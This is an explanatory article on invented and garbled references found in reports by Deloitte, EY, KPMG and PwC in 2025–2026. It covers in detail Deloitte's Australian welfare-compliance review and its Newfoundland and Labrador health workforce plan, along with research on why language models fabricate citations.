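# AI-generated errors in reports by the Big Four accounting firms, 2025–2026

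## The firms, the reports and the ways a reference can be false

The Big Four are Deloitte, EY (Ernst & Young), KPMG and PwC (PricewaterhouseCoopers), the world's four largest accounting and consulting networks. Their traditional business is the audit, an independent check of a company's accounts. They also sell tax advice and consulting, and their clients include governments. Between August 2025 and July 2026, outside readers found invented or garbled references and unsupported claims in reports by all four. Critics attributed the errors to generative AI, software that writes text on request.

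Deloitte is the largest of the four, with yearly revenue of $74.5 billion (Bramwell, *Deloitte Sees 5.7% Increase in Global Revenue During FY 2026*, 2026). PwC took in $60.2 billion (Bramwell, *PwC Global Revenue Exceeds $60 Billion in FY 2026*, 2026) and EY took in $57 billion (Bramwell, *EY Global Revenue Grows to $57 Billion in FY 2026*, 2026). KPMG took in $39.8 billion in the year to September 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *KPMG Posts 5% Global Growth Boosted by Tax, Managed Services*, 2025).

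### Networks of separate firms

A client who hires PwC hires one of its member firms, a legally separate national or regional firm that works under the PwC name. PwC says that many countries require accounting firms to have local owners, so its member firms "do not and cannot currently operate as a corporate multinational". PwC Australia (2024) gave a parliamentary committee the same reason and added that international law firms are often structured the same way.

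An English company at the centre of PwC coordinates strategy, brand, risk and quality, but it owns none of the member firms and serves no clients. Member firms can use the PwC name and the network's methods, and in return they agree to follow its standards. Deloitte describes its network of about 450,000 people in nearly the same terms. It says the network is neither a partnership nor a single firm, and that members share a brand, methods and service standards but serve their clients independently of one another.

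When a report goes wrong in one country, only the firm there is formally responsible for it. In Deloitte Australia's *Apology* (2025), a letter to the government department that had received a faulty report, the chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised on behalf of Deloitte Australia alone. The letterhead limits each member firm's liability to its own acts and omissions.

That settles who pays, but it is less useful for deciding who should have prevented the error, since the firms share quality standards and publish every report under the common name. The KPMG case also fits the pattern poorly, because KPMG International, the London company that coordinates the member firms, published that report itself.

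### Who pays for a report, and who can complain about it

A named client orders and pays for a commissioned report. The client relies on the report to make a decision, and its contract lets it press for corrections or a refund. Both Deloitte cases involved commissioned reports. The Australian government bought a review of its welfare compliance system for $440,000, according to Going Concern, and later recovered part of the fee. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador bought a health workforce plan for $1.6 million, according to The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026). The people such reports affect most, including welfare recipients and nurses, are not parties to the contract.

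The firms pay for promotional reports, which they call "thought leadership", and give them away to attract clients. The PwC papers at issue were meant to help the firm's partners win consulting work in the Middle East, according to International Accounting Bulletin. People do rely on these reports (a newspaper article cited EY Canada's), but they paid no fee that they could reclaim. PwC's website also carries a notice that its content is general information and no substitute for professional advice.

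The firm decides whether to correct a faulty report or withdraw it. Information Age reported that EY Canada withdrew its report and said it was "reviewing the circumstances" of publication. KPMG also withdrew its report. PwC Middle East told the *Financial Times* that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", according to The Decoder.

### How a language model invents a reference

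A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. Hallucination is the usual term for false content that a model produces as if it were fact. The best-known recent account of the cause is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech.

Their paper opens with an example that resembles a request for a reference. They asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a title, a year and a university. One answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, Carnegie Mellon, 2001. No model got the title or the year right, but every answer looked plausible.

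The form of a reference is easy for a model to learn because it hardly varies: author, year, title, publisher, and perhaps a volume and page numbers. The content is harder because a surname, for example, doesn't predict a page range. Unless the particular combination appeared often enough in the training data for the model to retain it, the model has to fill in likely details.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. They imagine using the model to sort statements into valid and false, on a test set with equal numbers of each, and prove that

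error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements occur in the training text. Both terms should be small for references, because a real article has one correct page range and many plausible wrong ones, and ordinary training pushes δ towards zero. A model that cannot distinguish true references from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

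For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, a model's minimum error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears often enough for the model to get it right, but a consultancy's white paper from 2022 probably appears too rarely for the model to cite it reliably.

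All this applies to a model after its first stage of training. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, which is mathematically possible because "I don't know" is not an error. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are marked. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns an average of 0.1 points more than admitting ignorance. They propose deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer would lose nine points. This argument about incentives is less secure than the bound because the paper includes no experiment in which new marking reduced hallucinations. It fits the dissertation example, where three models that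 could have declined to answer all guessed.

### What changes when the model can search the web

Search helps because the model can read a page instead of recalling it. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but point out that the same grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful. Search also introduces errors, especially in "deep research" agents, which run many searches and assemble the results into a long report with citations.

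In such a system, one component searches and condenses what it finds, another writes notes from the condensed text, and an "orchestrator" writes the final report, largely from the notes. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare the process to a game of telephone. They sampled sentences from each component of three open-source systems and checked them against the material that component had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, extracts copied from a single page were faulty 3.8% of the time and notes 70.8% of the time, although the figure for notes includes missing or incomplete citations as well as false statements. A source's title can change at any of these steps if the model rewrites it from a summary. When the researchers gave the orchestrator raw extracts instead of notes and told it to avoid uncited information, the share of properly supported claims rose by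 5%.

Web addresses can also be false. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked more than 50,000 addresses cited by ten commercial systems. Most of the systems were models from 2024 and 2025, close in age to the reports in question. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses led to no page and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. The researchers suspect that the models combine patterns from several retrieved pages into one plausible address, but they could not confirm this without access to the systems' internals.

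The most common failure in these tests is citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions and checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. Among leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. As the limit on one model's searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, its share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%.

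Those figures probably overstate the problem somewhat, because another language model did the judging and counted uncertain cases as failures, and the method applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. The gap between relevance and support is still wide. The researchers work for PwC's American firm.

### Fabricated, altered and unsupported

An invented example helps distinguish the errors. Suppose the Harbour Institute published a study in 2023, *Ferry Use in Small Ports*, which found that 40% of passengers booked by telephone.

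A fabricated reference points to a work that does not exist. A consultant's report on ferries might cite "Lindqvist and Osei, 'Passenger Loyalty in Regional Ferry Networks', *Journal of Coastal Transport*, 2022", when neither the article nor the journal exists. Professional formatting does not guarantee that a work is real. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), an analysis of 100 false citations in papers at a leading AI conference, gives the example of an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an invented volume number, page range and web address.

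An altered reference points to a real work but gets its title, author, date or publisher wrong. The ferry report might cite "Harbour Institute, *Digital Booking Trends in Small Ports*, 2024". With some patience, a reader could guess which study was meant, but couldn't be certain. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for software that checks references, lists typical alterations, such as swapping a technical term for a related one, paraphrasing a title or dropping an author. People make some of these mistakes too, so an altered reference is weaker evidence of AI than a fabricated one.

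An unsupported citation refers to a real work that does not contain the claim it is cited for. Here the ferry report gives the correct title, date and web address for the Harbour Institute's study, but cites it for the claim that most passengers now book through an AI assistant. The study does not cover AI assistants. A reference checker, software that searches for each cited work and flags those it cannot match, would pass the reference, so somebody has to read the study to find the error.

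A reference can misdescribe a source that supports the claim, or correctly identify one that doesn't, and the KPMG report has examples of both. The evidence comes from GPTZero, which sells a reference checker and an AI text detector, which estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a passage. In the KPMG instalment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero judges in one table whether each reference is correct and in another whether the source backs the claim. KPMG gave the right title for a magazine article about the bank UBS, but the article does not describe the kind of AI that KPMG cited it for. A press release from the carmaker Škoda does support the text, although KPMG got its title wrong.

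Any count of "false references" therefore depends on which errors it includes. GPTZero uses the term "vibe citation" for a reference whose errors probably came from generative AI. The term covers fabricated and altered references but not unsupported ones. The PwC instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found only four vibe citations across four reports, but it also lists many real sources that do not support the claims attached to them.

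### The five cases

On 29 July 2026, The Next Web called PwC the fourth of the Big Four to be caught. The four firms account for five cases, because Deloitte has two, and eight reports, because the PwC case involves four.

Most of the dates are well established. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) dates the KPMG report to 28 October 2025 and GPTZero's findings on it to 12 June 2026. The Next Web implies that EY Canada withdrew its report in June 2026, but Ghani, an accounting manager writing in a magazine for accountants, places the withdrawal in May. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* dates the EY report itself only to late 2025.

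| Firm | Report | Client | Published | Errors became public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | Targeted Compliance Framework final report | Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations | July 2025 | August 2025 | Apology, partial refund, amended report |
| Deloitte Canada | Health workforce plan | Government of Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2025 | November 2025 | Admission of errors, amended report |
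| EY Canada | *Points of Attack* | None (promotional) | Late 2025 | May 2026 | Withdrawal |
| KPMG International | *Total Experience* | None (promotional) | October 2025 | June 2026 | Withdrawal |
| PwC Middle East | *Transforming Governance* and three others | None (promotional) | 2024 to 2026 | July 2026 | Changes to some citations |

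## Deloitte's welfare compliance report for the Australian government

Most Australians on unemployment payments must meet "mutual obligations", such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Targeted Compliance Framework sets the penalties for missing them, from a suspended payment to the loss of all income support, and an IT system applies many of those penalties automatically. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework.

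By late 2024 DEWR had doubts about whether the system followed the law. According to briefings it later released, DEWR reported problems on 27 November to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies. The Ombudsman investigated and produced two reports. The first, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, examined whether officials had acted lawfully when they used automated processes to cancel people's income support.

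DEWR also wanted an outside check of the system itself, and on 23 December 2024 it hired Deloitte to compare the system's computer code with the legislation and policies behind it. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to the government procurement notice that CFO Dive cites. Deloitte had won almost A$25 million in contracts from DEWR since 2021, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), which reproduces an article from the *Australian Financial Review*.

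Deloitte's Statement of Assurance, dated 18 June 2025, assessed the current state of the framework. Its Final Report, dated 4 July, added analysis and recommendations, and DEWR published it on its website. According to Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report*, Deloitte criticised a lack of "traceability" between the framework's rules and the legislation and reported defects in the system.

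### The email of 1 July

Three days before the Final Report was due, a DEWR official emailed Deloitte to settle the week's timetable. DEWR would send its last edits on Wednesday, Deloitte would fix the formatting and remove the "draft" watermark on Thursday, and the finished report would arrive on Friday. The official also listed twelve "initial formatting issues", nine of which concerned web links in the footnotes. Three links led to "page not found" errors, and the rest had a stray space in the address. Deloitte replied within the hour to confirm that the report would be dated 4 July.

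The email, which DEWR released under freedom of information law, shows that somebody at the department had looked at the footnotes before delivery. But it is weak evidence that DEWR missed a warning about AI, because a stray space is an ordinary typing or layout fault and links break when government web pages move. The references that later caused the trouble were to books and journal articles, and Deloitte had given no web addresses for them, so somebody would have had to search for the publications themselves to find the errors.

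### The invented books and the invented quotation

On 22 August 2025, a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* sent DEWR a list of errors that a "welfare academic" had found. Paoli (2025) reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that Christopher Rudge, who works on health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had flagged hallucinations in Deloitte's report.

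Deloitte's report cited two books by Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public law, who confirmed that neither existed. They were *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, supposedly a study of Centrelink, the government service that pays benefits, and *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion*. Deloitte listed both as published in 2021 by Federation Press, a real legal publisher. Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles, and her actual book on the rule of law, *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, came out in 2017.

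The Final Report cites the book about Centrelink in six footnotes, each with a different page range, including 47–9, 112–15 and 122–5. A reader would naturally assume from such precise references that somebody had consulted the book.

The journalist also asked about a 2012 article by Carolyn Adams in the *University of New South Wales Law Journal*, which did not seem to exist either. Deloitte cited a real article by Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar, with the right journal, year and issue but the wrong title. The journalist said Carney's argument went against the recommendation it was cited to support, which Deloitte disputed. By the earlier definitions, the Crawford and Adams references are fabricated and the Carney reference is altered.

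Five days later the journalist identified errors in Deloitte's references to a court case. Deanna Amato had sued the Commonwealth over "robodebt", an automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, and in November 2019 Justice Davies of the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. Deloitte quoted "Justice Davis" as saying, at paragraphs 25 and 26, that officials could not reduce a person's entitlements on the basis of "an assumption unsupported by evidence". The orders do not contain those words and have no paragraph 25 or 26. Deloitte attributed a second quotation, which was real, to paragraph 30 instead of paragraph 9. In three places it also cited the case using the citation for an unrelated migration case.

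The quotation is probably the most serious error in the report. DEWR had hired Deloitte to find out whether a welfare system complied with the law, and Deloitte attributed a statement about the law to a judge who never made it. The statement sounds like a reasonable summary of robodebt's lesson, which makes the error harder to catch.

### DEWR checks the footnotes

DEWR's staff then checked the references one at a time. In two lists, they marked each reference as "accurate" or needing review, noted any problems, and added a link if they found the source. The lists are undated, but they include corrections that Deloitte supplied on 22 August, so the staff must have finished them after that. The longer list covers the Final Report. The shorter one is untitled and apparently covers the Statement of Assurance.

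| Document | Accurate | For review | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final Report | 94 | 46 | 140 |
| Statement of Assurance | 32 | 13 | 45 |

These totals are counts of entries, which do not match footnotes exactly because some footnotes cite two or three works and some entries cover several consecutive footnotes. About a third of the entries for the Final Report needed review.

Many of the 46 problems are small. Deloitte swapped the first names of two accounting scholars, misspelled an author's name and gave the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report. In one entry the only complaint is that the government has since updated a policy. But in 21 entries, by the same count, the staff could not find the cited source or wrote that it did not exist. Nine of these are the Crawford and Carney references that the journalist had already raised, and one is the Adams article. The others include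 a paper on planning software releases, an article on "the meaning of transparency" and a study of Swedish welfare policy. The staff were probably working quickly, and a work they could not find may still exist.

Deloitte cited three times a speech it attributed to "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", at a forum on administrative law in September 2014. The checker found a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes, and noted that the forum had met in July and November of that year. Deloitte also cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act, the main statute behind the framework, but the staff could not find them. This mistake and the invented book about Centrelink appear in both documents, so the errors began no later than the Statement of Assurance in June.

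Staff probably counted too many references as accurate. They flagged the Ombudsman's report three times for having the wrong number, but passed it in two other footnotes with the same mistake. They also passed two references that place one article by Carney in two different law journals. One web address they marked accurate ends with "dewr.gov.au" and "+2" run together, which resembles the link labels included in text copied from ChatGPT. Staff marked a reference accurate if the work existed and its details were right, but nobody recorded whether the work supported what Deloitte had written.

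Even so, the check is the best available measure of the problem. On 22 August Deloitte had offered corrections to eleven footnotes, all citing the four works in the journalist's email, but DEWR's staff looked further and found more errors.

### Deloitte's first explanation

DEWR had forwarded the journalist's first questions to Deloitte early that afternoon and asked for an answer by the end of the day. At 4:24 Deloitte sent a draft press statement. In it, the firm stood by its findings, described the content of each cited article as accurate, and said that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources".

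That fairly describes the Carney reference but not the Crawford books, which had no corresponding sources. A DEWR official replied fifteen minutes later and declined to comment on or approve the statement.

Deloitte's formal letter came that evening. The firm told DEWR that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only" and did not affect the substance of the report. It defended its use of Carney's article, promised a revised report shortly and apologised for "any inconvenience caused", but the letter did not mention AI.

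Five days later, the assurance no longer held. The errors about the Amato case were in the main text, in Deloitte's summary of the proceedings. When the journalist's second set of questions arrived on 27 August, DEWR's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, asked Deloitte for a full review of all references, citations and other statements that needed correcting. She also asked the recipient for their "personal assurance" that the corrected report would be verified before DEWR received it. She had already written that morning about the effect on confidence in the findings.

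### The AI that DEWR approved and the AI it did not know about

In the released correspondence, Deloitte first attributes the errors to AI in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which oversees the panel of consultants through which DEWR had hired the firm. Finance later released the text of the letter, which is the fullest account Deloitte has given of what its staff did.

Deloitte described two separate uses of AI, and DEWR had agreed to the first. During the review, Deloitte proposed using a language model to help analyse the system's computer code, and gave DEWR a document setting out the approach, tools and risks, and how it would manage those risks. DEWR did its own assessment before consenting. The tool was based on ChatGPT and ran in DEWR's own cloud account, under a licence DEWR held.

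The second use came at the end of the project, just before Deloitte issued the documents. Staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI platform, for what the firm called "publishing related tasks". MyAssist ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. There were two such tasks:

- Staff had already prepared a summary of the Amato case. They pasted it into the tool and asked for a shorter one.
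- They gave the tool a full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked it to complete the citations according to a style guide.

Deloitte told Finance that these tools had produced the citation errors and that a further review had found more "inaccurate outputs". Nobody in the correspondence attributes the errors to the code analysis.

This account makes the Amato errors fairly easy to understand. A model that shortens a summary of a judgment works without the judgment's text, and it can turn a paraphrase into a quotation. The invented books are harder to explain. If a draft footnote contained little more than Crawford's name and a subject, the model had to supply a title, a publisher and page numbers, not just format them, and Kalai and colleagues' work suggests that it would guess. But Deloitte also said that staff had supplied the complete list of sources. It did not explain how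 nonexistent books ended up in the footnotes, or whether they were on the list from the start.

Deloitte also defended its procedures, writing that everyone on the team had been trained in the responsible use of AI, including the importance of checking all output against the source material. It said the team had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The sources cited in the Crawford footnotes do not exist, so it is difficult to see how anyone could have checked those footnotes against them.

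Finance was considering whether the affair counted as a "significant event". Standard government contracts require suppliers to report, among other things, matters that could harm the government's reputation. Deloitte maintained that neither the errors nor the newspaper article could have a material adverse effect of the kind its contract covered.

### What Deloitte had told DEWR

Deloitte had also assured Finance that it had informed DEWR of "the nature and cause of the errors". Rishniw objected to this in a letter dated 8 September, which DEWR released in a second set of papers. She confirmed that DEWR had agreed to the use of AI on the code. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised immediately for the errors but had described them as poorly transcribed citations, and had "at no point" told DEWR that generative AI was the cause. She asked Deloitte to correct the statement in writing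 and to copy her into any further letters to Finance about the contract.

Deloitte later acknowledged that it had not initially told DEWR about its use of AI, according to amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of another *Australian Financial Review* article. According to Rishniw's letter, Deloitte also acknowledged that staff had not followed its internal policy on telling clients about the use of AI.

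DEWR knew that Deloitte was using AI, but Deloitte concealed, or at least failed to mention, the use that mattered. The correspondence does not show which. The letter of 22 August may have been written without knowledge of how the footnotes came about. By 2 September the firm certainly knew, and it told Finance before it told DEWR, its client.

Rishniw considered the damage more serious than Deloitte had. She wrote that the errors risked "undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis and recommendations, and that they created a reputational risk for both DEWR and Deloitte.

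### The revised report

Deloitte sent new versions of both documents on 26 September. In the covering letter, it said its chief risk officer had directed an "independent" review, which was carried out within Deloitte. The firm had corrected the footnotes and reference lists, rewritten the summary of the Amato case and made "grammatical and structural edits" to the text. It said none of these changes affected its findings or recommendations.

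Deloitte had also added a disclosure about AI to the methodology. According to the letter, the disclosure covered the agreed use of AI, which was to analyse code. Nobody had blamed that use for the errors. The letter does not mention any disclosure of Deloitte's use of AI on the citations and the case summary, which had caused the errors. If Deloitte's list of changes is complete, the revised report did not disclose that use.

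DEWR published the new version on Friday 3 October, just before a long weekend in much of the country, as Region pointed out. DEWR's website described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", which understated them. Region reported that more than a dozen errors had been removed, and DEWR's own staff had marked 46 entries for review. The changes also affected the summary of the Amato case, which was neither a reference nor a footnote.

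An unnamed source told the *Australian Financial Review* that Deloitte's internal review had linked the problems to human error, according to RealKM's copy of the article. A month earlier, Deloitte had confirmed to Finance in writing that AI tools had produced the errors. Both statements can be true if the human error was a failure to check the tools' output, but the public heard only the human error explanation from inside the firm.

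Karp reported in the same newspaper that two academics questioned the relevance of the works that Deloitte's new version cited in place of the false ones. On 3 February 2026 DEWR replaced the report again. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2026) gives the reason only as "identified corrections".

DEWR kept using Deloitte's recommendations throughout. It noted in its briefings that the Ombudsman's findings shared themes with Deloitte's, including poor alignment with the legislation and poor traceability. A taskforce was combining the recommendations of several reviews into one plan.

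### Why the refund was A$97,587.11

Rishniw asked for the refund in the letter of 8 September. It covered the final instalment of Deloitte's A$440,000 fee, which was A$97,587.11 including tax, or about 22% of the total, and Deloitte kept roughly A$342,000.

The sum came from the contract, which made the last payment conditional on Deloitte delivering a final report "that met professional quality standards". Its report did not meet them. Rishniw also cited the firm's failure to follow its own policy on telling clients about AI. She did not estimate how much of the work was unsound or how much staff time DEWR had spent on the affair. The 22% therefore reflects how the contract divided the payments, and is a poor guide to how bad the report was.

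DEWR at first confirmed the refund but would not say how much it was. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, obtained the figure from Finance on 8 October at Senate estimates, the regular hearings at which senators question officials about government spending. The Greens called for a full refund and complained in their press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), that Deloitte had returned less than a quarter of the money. Deborah O'Neill, a Labor senator, said that Deloitte had a "human intelligence problem", according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

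According to the Greens, Finance officials also admitted at the hearing that they had learned of the errors from the press and that they considered Deloitte's conduct "troubling", though they would not call it unethical.

### The apology

DEWR's own hearing came the next day, 9 October. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Supplementary Budget Estimates 2025–26* (2025) lists the Deloitte review and the wider use of AI by DEWR's consultants among the hearing's topics. Natalie James, DEWR's head, told senators that Deloitte had not apologised.

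She later corrected this to say that Deloitte had apologised on 22 August, but only for the inconvenience. The distinction is reasonable, although according to Rishniw's letter, Deloitte's staff had also immediately apologised for the errors themselves.

Deloitte Australia's full apology arrived in a letter on 14 October, the day James met its chief executive, Joanne Gorton. The firm accepted that the report fell below its own standards and took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but Gorton did not mention AI. The firm had admitted less in its letter of 2 September, when it told Finance that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with their training but missed some errors.

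### What happened afterwards

Finance wrote to Deloitte again on 27 October. It asked whether the people who investigated the errors were independent of those who had made them, and whether other clients had raised similar concerns about AI. It also asked how Deloitte had satisfied itself that its other work contained no undetected errors. The *Australian Financial Review* printed the questions without any answers from Deloitte. Finance also wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the previous year to ask about the standard of its work.

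Senators returned to the subject at a hearing on 3 December, where Pocock raised recently reported AI errors in Deloitte's report for a Canadian province. Officials said that Finance was still investigating whether Deloitte had breached the Supplier Code of Conduct, the government's minimum standards for its contractors, and that DEWR could seek more money from the firm if it had. The investigation covered the errors and Deloitte's actions after the first ones were made public. Finance was also reviewing the firm's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

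James told the hearing she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check the AI's output, but did not know how many. The same day, the *Australian Financial Review* reported that the partner responsible for the report was "retiring" from the firm. The newspaper named neither its source nor the partner. Pocock responded, "Removing one bad apple from Deloitte won't change the organisational culture".

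James had lost her job by February 2026, and Rishniw was acting head of the department. The Senate Education and Employment Legislation Committee's *Additional Estimates 2025-26* (2026) lists James's termination and performance as a topic of the hearing on 11 February, but does not connect them with the Deloitte report. The committee also discussed the Targeted Compliance Framework that day. Deloitte's use of AI was a listed topic in October and December, but not in February.

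The Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for the same round of hearings, reports no breaches of the Supplier Code in three half-yearly returns to the Senate. The returns cover only consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million, and DEWR's was far smaller, so this does not clear Deloitte. The briefing's background notes on suppliers in trouble cover PwC and the research company McNair yellowSquares, among others, but not Deloitte. Finance suspended McNair in August 2024 from the panel through which DEWR later hired Deloitte, and the suspension lasted a year.

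Deloitte remained a major supplier. The latest return in the briefing, for July to December 2025, includes four Deloitte contracts with other parts of the government, worth about A$27 million in total. One of these was with Finance, for property advice.

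## Deloitte's health workforce report for Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian report that Senator Pocock raised in December 2025 was a staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador's health service. The province was short of nurses and doctors, and Health Accord NL, a plan for reforming its health system, had recommended long-term workforce planning. The provincial government asked for bids in March 2022. A year later, its *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023) announced that Deloitte had won the contract, then worth C$1.1 million.

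The province eventually paid about C$1.6 million including tax, according to The Canadian Press' *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). The 15% sales tax would account for only about a third of the increase.

The government published the Health Human Resources Plan, which was meant to guide a decade of hiring, on 29 May 2025. In the 526-page plan, Deloitte projected how many workers the province would need in 21 health occupations over ten years and made more than 100 recommendations, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025). The recommendations covered how to keep and recruit staff and which non-clinical tasks to automate. When work on the plan began in 2023, the president of the province's medical association said recruiters and educators needed to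 know exactly how many new doctors to aim for each year.

VOCM, a local radio station, reported that the plan had critics from the start. The nurses' union complained that its data was outdated, and the opposition New Democratic Party said it contained nothing new. Neither complaint was about the references. In June the government chose Deloitte for another job, a review of nursing staff levels, and announced the choice in *Provincial Government Selects Preferred Proponent for Core Staffing Review* (2025).

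### The four false references

In September 2025, Radio-Canada found at least 15 references to nonexistent sources in the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for Newfoundland and Labrador's schools, which gave journalists in the province a reason to check footnotes in other reports. On 22 November, the local online news outlet The Independent published Justin Brake's investigation of the Deloitte plan, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.*, which identified at least four references to articles that did not exist or appeared not to.

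Two of the citations supported claims about money. Deloitte wrote that financial incentives "have inherent cost savings benefits" because they cost less than recruiting and training new employees. It cited "The cost-effectiveness of a rural retention program for registered nurses in Canada" and named Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor at the University of Northern British Columbia, as a co-author. MacLeod told The Independent that her team had studied rural nursing but had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis or had the financial data for one.

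Deloitte also called local recruitment "typically the most cost-effective strategy", because it avoids relocation packages and reduces turnover. It cited "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada", supposedly by Gail Tomblin Murphy of Dalhousie University and six others. Tomblin Murphy said the paper "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of the six. She and some of the others had studied the economics of recruitment. Both references therefore name real specialists on subjects close to their own, so a reader who recognised the names would have had little reason to doubt the references.

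The third reference concerned respiratory therapists. On page 207, Deloitte wrote that researchers had "found" that therapists in acute care reported more work and stress because of the pandemic. It cited an article in the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy*, but its link to the journal's website led to an article on a different subject. Checking for dead links, as a DEWR official had done with the Australian report, would not have caught this. The society that owns the journal later confirmed that it had never published the cited article.

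Deloitte cited the fourth reference for a claim about virtual care (appointments by phone or video). The Independent did not describe the reference further, but Deloitte acknowledged to the government that all four were incorrect.

The claims about money needed a source more than the one about respiratory therapists, because few people would dispute that the pandemic made hospital work harder. Whether a retention bonus saves money depends on its size and on how many nurses stay because of it, and MacLeod's team never had the kind of data needed to work that out.

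Four is also a minimum, because The Independent did not claim to have checked every reference and the province left the full check to Deloitte. In Australia, DEWR's own staff checked the footnotes and found many more errors than the journalist had.

### Deloitte Canada's statement

Deloitte did not answer The Independent's questions before the story came out. On 25 November it sent a statement from an unnamed spokesperson, which the outlet reported in *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The firm denied writing the report with AI, but acknowledged that it had "selectively used" it "to support a small number of research citations". It accepted full responsibility for the quality of its work, including the accuracy of the citations. It said it "firmly stands behind the recommendations" and was making a small number of corrections that did not affect the findings.

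The phrase "to support" citations could mean several things, and Deloitte Canada did not name a tool or describe a task in its statement. Deloitte Australia, by contrast, had told the Department of Finance which tools its staff used and for what. In December, Deloitte Canada did not respond to questions about what part of its emailed statement meant, according to a Canadian Press story carried by paNOW.

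Staff may have written the claims first and then asked a model for sources. The false titles fit this fairly well, because each closely follows the sentence it was supposed to support. But a model could also have produced the same titles from a draft citation that contained only a name and a subject.

Chris Bruce, a resident of the province, took the first view. He called it "a very backwards way to do research", since a consultant should read the literature before drawing conclusions. If Deloitte worked this way, the fault began before anyone used an AI tool, and correcting the references would not fix it.

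According to CTV News, Deloitte also wrote in the plan that generative AI could "revolutionize health care" and recommended that the health service look into a "digital human teammate", an AI agent that could interact with hospital patients.

### The government's reply and Deloitte's part in it

By the time the errors became public, Tony Wakeham's Progressive Conservatives had replaced the Liberal government that commissioned the plan. Wakeham had quickly called the mistakes in the Education Accord embarrassing to the Liberals, but his government took longer to comment on the errors in Deloitte's report.

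The Independent had given the health department until 20 November to respond to its findings. *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) describes internal emails that the outlet obtained under access to information law. An hour before the deadline, a communications officer circulated a draft reply, with a note saying that the health minister, Lela Evans, her deputy minister and "Deloitte" had approved it. Less than an hour later, the officer wrote that Deloitte had requested "a small edit". The department sent nothing that day. Almost 24 hours after the deadline, another official told colleagues that Evans "was not comfortable" with the reply and had written her own, which the department eventually used.

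The department told Brake that it had consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the firm's review of the citations. That may be true of the edit, which the government blacked out before releasing the emails, but it is harder to reconcile with a note in which the department listed Deloitte among those who had approved the whole reply about the firm. In Australia, Deloitte had sent DEWR a draft of its own press statement, and an official had declined to approve it.

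The version Evans wrote went out on 22 November, a few hours after the story, and appears in The Independent's *Provincial government responds to Deloitte report found to contain false citations*. The department had directed Deloitte to check the citations and the literature review, and would decide how serious the problem was once the firm reported back. But an official had already told the province's largest public sector union that the errors did not affect the overall plan. Jerry Earle, the union's president, said an employee who made the same mistake would probably face discipline.

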